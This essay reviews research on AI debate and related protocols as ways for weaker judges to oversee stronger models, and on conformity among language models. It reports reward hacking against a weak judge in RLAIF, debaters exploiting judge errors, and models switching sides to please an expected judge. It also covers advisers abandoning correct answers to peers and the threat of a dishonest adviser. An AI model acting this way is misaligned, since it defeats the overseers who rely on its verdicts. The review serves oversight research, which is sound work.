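In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tried to predict when debate will help. In their debates, an AI proposed a solution to a problem and defended it. A second copy of the same model acted as critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution, and argued for that view. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers did not assign any AI a false answer to defend, which removed the handicap that consultancy has in most other studies.

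The problems were programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

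| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.140 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.014 | 82% | 31% |
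| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.002 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to it. The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's remarks instead of testing them. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so their effects can't be separated, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

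In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a separate post about the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case from each group. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of points n and a given total s for the sizes of all its branches. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so the program would fail when n and s are both 3, because the total must be at least 5. The judge redid the calculation itself and rejected the program.

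In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program did no such thing. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, without looking at the code.

The successful case clearly supports the information route. The critic found one claim small enough to check, and the judge checked it with arithmetic it already knew. Nothing suggests that the judge became better at the next programming problem. The failed case shows that Laughlin's conditions for a demonstrable answer are not quite enough for an AI judge, which may be able to recognise the correct answer but not check for it.

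In the three successful pairings in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. A reader objected that debate could raise macro-F1, the score the paper uses, just by making judges less inclined to approve solutions, since a judge who approves 90% of solutions at random scores lower than one who approves half at random. This is a fair worry about macro-F1, but it doesn't explain the main result, because judges who had only become stricter would have rejected more correct solutions too.

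With a simpler prompt, debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 0.140 to 0.073, mostly because consultancy improved. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so debate's advantage probably did not come from extra computing power. In a rewritten version of the post from June 2026, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

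Debate had done badly in earlier tests. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that it did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions when the debaters were free to choose their answers. Judges did at least as well when they saw only the answers, without any arguments, as they did under either protocol. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency.

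### What rebuttals add

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the three successful pairings. Judges who read the whole debate reached the same verdict as judges who read only the opening statements on 94% to 99% of problems, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

Rebuttals might matter more to human judges, who often have doubts that an opening statement doesn't answer. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debates of one or two rounds, while Rahman and colleagues found a benefit from debates with three rounds and questions from the judge. However, those studies also differ in their debaters, their questions and what the judge could see. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues improved even though they read a finished debate and could not ask questions. Elasky and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which letting an AI judge ask questions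 made no significant difference to its accuracy, and say that Khan and colleagues found the same.

No experiment with human judges has yet removed only the rebuttals, so their value to human judges remains uncertain. AI judges reached nearly the same verdicts with and without rebuttals, which is evidence against the idea that rebuttals lead a judge to reorganise its thinking, at least on problems with checkable answers.

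All these experiments used free-form debate, in which debaters may say whatever they like within a length limit. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate and similar protocols do not apply to this format. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine it in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

A judge has good reason to be suspicious of a consultant that is wrong half the time. Real AI systems are right much more often, and people who know this may stop checking their answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that most experiments on scalable oversight miss this danger because they are designed so that judges who trust blindly do badly.

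Recchia and colleagues began with data from a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and those who had sent none did best. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra messages need not have done any harm. The simplest explanation of the results is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, although their success had looked like the result of careful questioning. A person who follows this strategy provides no check on a model that knows more than they do.

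Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of the people also saw a one-round debate, with an argument for each answer. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. People without the debate did significantly worse than if they had just accepted the model's answers, and people with the debate did no better than the model. The debate may have kept people from overruling the model when it was right, but it did not visibly help them catch the model's errors.

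The researchers recruited 106 freelancers for the main experiment, which covered 48 questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and did not use debate. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up, which gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

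This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and here the belief was that the AI was probably right. A second debater could reduce it by showing the judge the contrary evidence, but perhaps not if the judge knows which of the two answers the AI would have given without a debate. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as neutral and unaware of which side the AI favours. Developers could keep the judge unaware by hiding the AI's original answer, at least when they use debate to produce training data.

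### Training on the verdicts

The original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts. The experiments described so far did not do this, but researchers have begun to. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves, again using the questions about long stories. Judges became more accurate when they read the trained debaters, but training consultants to persuade a judge did not improve accuracy. Both kinds of training make a model better at defending whichever answer it has, but debate training also makes it better at attacking the other answer.

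A different group that included Zachary Kenton reports a more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgments serve as the rewards for training another. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

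The researchers trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. In debate training, one player produced a solution and another criticised it, and the judge remained accurate throughout. The debate-trained model reached a higher peak accuracy on unseen problems than the RLAIF model, recovering 45% of the performance gap by the researchers' measure, and kept this advantage through many more training steps.

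According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also found in 2026 that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems. Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors in debate training too, and Kenton's group had to restrict the players to keep the critic from doing so.

Kenton's group froze the judge, so training could not change how it reasoned. The critic could help it only by providing information about the solution being judged. Training did change the player that produced the solutions, which got better at problems nobody had debated. That improvement is closer to the transfer that psychologists look for in children, although the player learned from rewards and not from the arguments. The researchers could measure these effects only because a computer can check the answers to mathematics problems. Nobody yet knows whether the judge would perform as well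 on questions without such answers, where a developer could not easily notice that it had begun to fail.

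## Whether AI debaters should hold their positions or be free to concede

Children arguing about clay could change sides at any point, but AI debaters have to defend the same answer to the end. This rule prevents capitulation, but it also removes the freedom to change sides, which helped the children.

### What each rule costs

Debaters who can't concede have to keep looking for flaws in each other's case, whereas debaters who can concede may stop as soon as one of them does. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the rule against conceding also forces one of them to argue against it.

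On the other hand, the children who progressed often combined two partial views, such as height and width. Debaters who may only defend their own half leave the judge to combine them. A debater who must defend a losing position also has an incentive to obfuscate. And a concession can be useful evidence, because an objection that makes a capable system give up its answer is probably a good one.

That last argument holds only if AI systems concede for good reasons. The case for fixed positions also has a weakness, because people may respond differently to an argument when they know the speaker is playing a part.

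### Playing a part

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, each participant discussed a personal injury case by computer with what seemed to be three other people, whose messages the researchers had programmed. The group had to agree on compensation, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. Two of the others agreed with the participant, and in some groups the third argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed that this was the third person's real opinion, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

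Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better kind of devil's advocate would be as effective as an authentic dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In the devil's advocate groups, participants either didn't know what she really thought, knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew that she believed them. These differences had no significant effect. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the accomplice disagreed without being asked to.

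The most interesting case is the devil's advocate who believed her own arguments, because she differed from an ordinary dissenter only in having been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position. If so, letting an AI debater choose its preferred side would not help much, because it still couldn't concede.

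These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and neither problem had a correct answer. Unlike many judges, the participants also started with a view to defend. But the first result suggests that judges who already have an opinion could become more confident in it after hearing someone assigned to argue against it.

Research on groups at work also favours real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their preferred option, and appointing a devil's advocate had a weaker effect. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. They became less likely to persist with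 a losing choice when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned role may therefore be more useful alongside real disagreement than in place of it.

### Models that argue against their own answers

An AI model may not have opinions as a manager does, but it can give the same answer to a question each time it is asked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, treated this consistency as a sign of belief. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four models did not change their answers when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

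All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they did not test this.

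The judge's own opinions could explain part of the persuasive advantage. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing for it. Models from different companies probably share many moral views because they learn from similar text. If Claude 3.5 Haiku already agreed with the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs even if they argued no better. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether sincerity helped the judge find the truth.

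Carro and colleagues also told models about a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then let the models choose a side. The models often abandoned their own belief for the side they expected the judge to favour, but seldom did so when they knew nothing about the judge. Letting a debater choose its position therefore doesn't guarantee that it will argue for what it believes, and a debater that may concede could likewise make whatever concessions it expects the judge to like.

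### Disagreement resolution

Yuyang Jiang, Chacha Chen and colleagues propose a protocol that allows concessions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They borrow from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. The two AI systems act as advisers who are supposed to find the right answer together:

1. Each adviser answers the question independently. If their answers differ, each writes an argument for its own.
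2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are to be right.
4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree or have had five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives an answer.

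If the advisers disagreed about the price of Nadia and Tom's coat, the crux would be whether the 20% cut applies to the original price or the raised one. Once they settled that, they could work out the answer together.

The discussion can end with both advisers right, both wrong, or still in disagreement. Jiang and colleagues call the second outcome an agreement trap. They express the judge's accuracy approximately as:

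accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × R + (1 − d) × q × D

R is the share of questions on which both advisers end up right, and D is the share on which they still disagree. The judge rejects an agreed answer with probability a and, when the advisers still disagree, rejects both answers with probability d. If the judge instead chooses one of the two rival answers, q is the average probability that it is correct. Agreement traps, where both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, contribute almost nothing because the judge nearly always accepts that answer.

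Suppose, using invented figures, that the advisers agree on the right answer to 65 questions out of 100, agree on a wrong answer to 30, and don't resolve the other five. The judge accepts 99% of agreed answers, always picks one of the two answers in a dispute, and picks correctly 60% of the time. The accuracy is 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 67%. A judge who never chose wrongly in a dispute would raise it to only 69%, because only five questions are still in dispute. In debate, every question remains in dispute, so accuracy would be lower with the first judge, at 60%, but would reach 100% with the second.

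### What the advisers agreed on

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects. On each question, one adviser started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers | Overall |
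|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. Debate did remarkably badly, since a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would have been right half the time. The judge would have done better still by adopting the stronger adviser's first answer without any discussion. GPT-4o and Claude also helped the judge more when they advised independently, so any overall advantage of discussion over independent advice comes entirely from the other pair.

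The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer in 363 of 365 cases with one pair and in all 242 with the other. This was reasonable because the judge could answer only about a fifth of the questions alone, but it also means that the judge hardly checked the advisers' answers. Accuracy therefore depended on which adviser conceded.

A second analysis shows this more clearly. The researchers removed questions at random until each adviser's initial answers were right about half the time, so that neither was better to follow. Averaged over the 12 combinations, judges were then right 59% of the time after disagreement resolution and 42% after debate. Because the judges almost always followed the advisers, the adviser with the right answer must have prevailed somewhat more often than not. On the hardest questions, however, judges were right only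 about 35% of the time with GPT-4o and Claude, and the adviser who was right usually gave up the correct answer.

The advisers' confidence would have been a poor guide to these mistakes. Jiang and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, where lower is better, and counted "high" confidence as a probability of 75%. An adviser that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The actual scores were mostly about 0.1 and 0.5, so the advisers sounded nearly as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. The researchers prove that weak judges do better with disagreement resolution if the advisers are well calibrated, but these advisers were not.

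Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution. When the researchers grouped judges by unaided accuracy, the weakest group gained 6.3 points from disagreement resolution, while the two stronger groups lost 3.7 and 2.8 points. This comparison covers only the GPT-4o and Claude pair, but it fits the formula.

The protocol also assumes honest advisers. A dishonest one is probably a greater threat to disagreement resolution than to debate, though Jiang and colleagues hold that the two are similarly vulnerable. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser has to persuade only the other adviser, because the judge will accept whatever they agree on. In debate, it can't persuade its opponent to concede, so the judge at least hears the other case, although the opponent may still miss the flaw in the dishonest argument.

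### Models that change their answers in company

Whether AI models concede for good reasons also matters outside this protocol, because developers often have several models discuss a problem and then vote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it is closer to peer discussion than to debate before a judge, because the models may change their answers and usually no separate judge decides between them.

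Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, found that small models drifted towards agreement without being told to. In 362 debates on contentious topics, the final statements of two Llama debaters had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. The measure compares the meaning of texts, so two opposing statements on one topic could also score fairly high. When Reza told a different pair of models to be contrarian, they agreed less. A moderator trying to build consensus brought them closer together again.

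A model may also change its answer simply because somebody asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a control, much like the group of children who worked alone in the peer experiments. Five copies of GPT-4o answered thousands of questions. Where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider, always starting from the same first answer. In the control, it saw nothing from the others. Otherwise, it saw either their answers alone or their answers and reasons.

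In the control, the copies changed 37% of their answers without seeing anything from the others, so counting every change as conformity would have greatly overstated it. Among the answers that stayed the same in the control, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' answers. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

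Seeing the others' reasoning did not clearly help. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer until it saw that reasoning and then switched. Of these switches, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. On the disputed questions, individual answers were somewhat more accurate after full discussion (45.9%) than after private reconsideration (42.2%). But a majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35% of the time with either method, and discussion used 57% more text.

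Hao and colleagues also varied how many of a model's four peers had the right answer. The model was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer evidently helped a little, but the model's accuracy depended heavily on how many others agreed with that peer. "Truth wins" would predict a much larger effect from the first correct peer.

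Smaller models can do worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) had teams of ten identical models discuss difficult mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, models adopted the most popular answer 85.5% of the time. Teams often discarded a correct answer that at least one member had produced. Models that reconsidered alone did as well or better with less than half the text. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems, and had no assigned roles or instructions on how to discuss.

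### What remains after a model gives in

A later test that children take alone shows whether they accepted an answer or only went along with it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for a similar difference inside AI models. They asked a model for facts that take two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

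At that moment, the researchers decoded the model's internal activity to estimate which words it was ready to produce. They checked whether the unspoken link, Spain in this example, ranked among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated alternative did. A score of 0 means the link ranked there no more often than the alternative, and 1 is the maximum. The last two columns cover only models that had given in.

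| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score for the original link | Score with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A model could therefore state the group's answer while still representing the link behind its own. It would then seem like a child who says "All right, it's the same" but still believes that the sausage has more clay. Ni and Zou, however, call the link a represented premise, not a belief. It showed up even when the model couldn't see its earlier answer, so the model may work it out again each time it reads the question. Models that gave in also represented the link behind their peers' wrong answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the original link, only the two Qwen models went back to their first answers.

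Hiding the first answer also made the smallest Qwen model give in to the group 89% of the time, instead of 8%. Seeing its own answer seems to have helped this model resist the group, which is an argument for making advisers commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's.

A single peer rarely persuaded any of these models to change its answer, so results about majorities may not apply to a debate between two. The two advisers in disagreement resolution nevertheless agreed almost every time. They were told to look for the truth together, were allowed to change sides, and exchanged reasons over several turns. Many of their concessions may have been justified, but they conceded wrongly too often for a judge to treat their agreement as proof that they were right.

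### Panels of judges

Conformity can also affect the people or models who judge a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues had some judges answer alone after reading a debate and then discuss the question in a group. The discussion did not make human judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

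Combining people's separate answers worked better than discussion. The researchers calculated what groups would have decided by voting. When confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%. The gap between these figures and the discussion figures is small, and the two aren't directly comparable because these are group decisions and the discussion figures are individual answers. Still, groups apparently didn't need to talk to benefit from having several judges.

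AI judges were more easily swayed by one another. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. After reading a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

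Requiring consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Children, by contrast, gained more from working together when researchers told them to agree. This may be because researchers then tested each child alone on another problem, which a child who had merely given in would still need to understand, whereas they scored the panels on the agreed verdict itself.

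Mixed panels, which combined different AI models with different assigned personal backgrounds, did better. The table shows how often minority judges switched during discussion, grouped by their initial belief.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who switched | Minority judges with the false belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
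| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, judges who were right gave up their positions more readily than judges who were wrong, even though the correct judges had reported slightly more confidence. In mixed panels, the better-informed minority kept its position more often. The difference between the two kinds of panel was significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

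Different models probably make different mistakes, so they have something to correct in one another, as the students with different misconceptions about decimals did. But the experiment changed the models and their invented backgrounds together, so we can't tell which helped. Making panels larger did not reliably improve accuracy, and seven copies of a model that share an error are not much better than three.

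### Yielding without embarrassment

These results resemble relational regulation, especially the kind in which people yield to avoid defeat. Models join the majority, give up correct answers, and sometimes keep traces of what they would have said alone. The cause may be different, however, because the classroom account depends on a threat to a person's competence, and these experiments don't show that an AI model feels such a threat.

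More simply, a model may treat other answers as evidence and count them. This fits the results from Hao and colleagues, where accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. Counting answers would be sensible if the peers were independent, but copies of one model tend to be wrong on the same questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna favour another explanation, that developers' training has made models too agreeable. People reward a system for agreeing with them, and it learns to agree with other systems as well.

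*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It tested 12 models by showing them a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted this answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. People in a comparable 1990 experiment showed the same pattern much more strongly, with 32% conforming without labels, 58% to their own group and 8% to the other.

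Some of the groups were meaningless. A model that had been told only that it was in Group Blue followed a wrong majority from Group Green just 4.2% of the time. The number of peers can't explain this, because it was the same. The model may have learned from human writing that people side with their own group. If so, it could reproduce the pattern without the feelings that cause it in people.

The effect of an ally suggests that the embarrassment of standing alone, which helps explain why people conform, doesn't explain why models do. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people heard a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. Conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person answered correctly, because an ally makes it less embarrassing to disagree. Soffer and colleagues gave their models such an ally, and it made almost no difference when it belonged to the same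 group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%.

Asking the models to reason before answering cut their conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership. This resembles epistemic regulation, since a model that works on the problem relies less on who gave each answer. But reasoning also makes models better at the tasks, and a model that can find the answer itself has less need for others' answers.

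For now, the classroom account describes these models' behavior better than it explains it. A closer test would copy the experiment with the two kinds of confederate. Two peers would raise the same objections, but one would question the model's answer and the other its competence, while a control model reconsidered its answer alone. If attacks on competence made models yield more, or keep their answers more often, the resemblance to the classroom would extend beyond the outcome to what causes it.

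Developers can take some precautions without knowing why an adviser concedes. They can record each adviser's answer before any discussion, as psychologists do with a pretest, and ask again afterwards in a fresh conversation that contains the problem but not the other adviser's conclusion. They can also follow the order used in constructive controversy, in which both sides make their best case before either may drop it. A judge would then hear the objections before any agreement, and could ask why an adviser changed its position.
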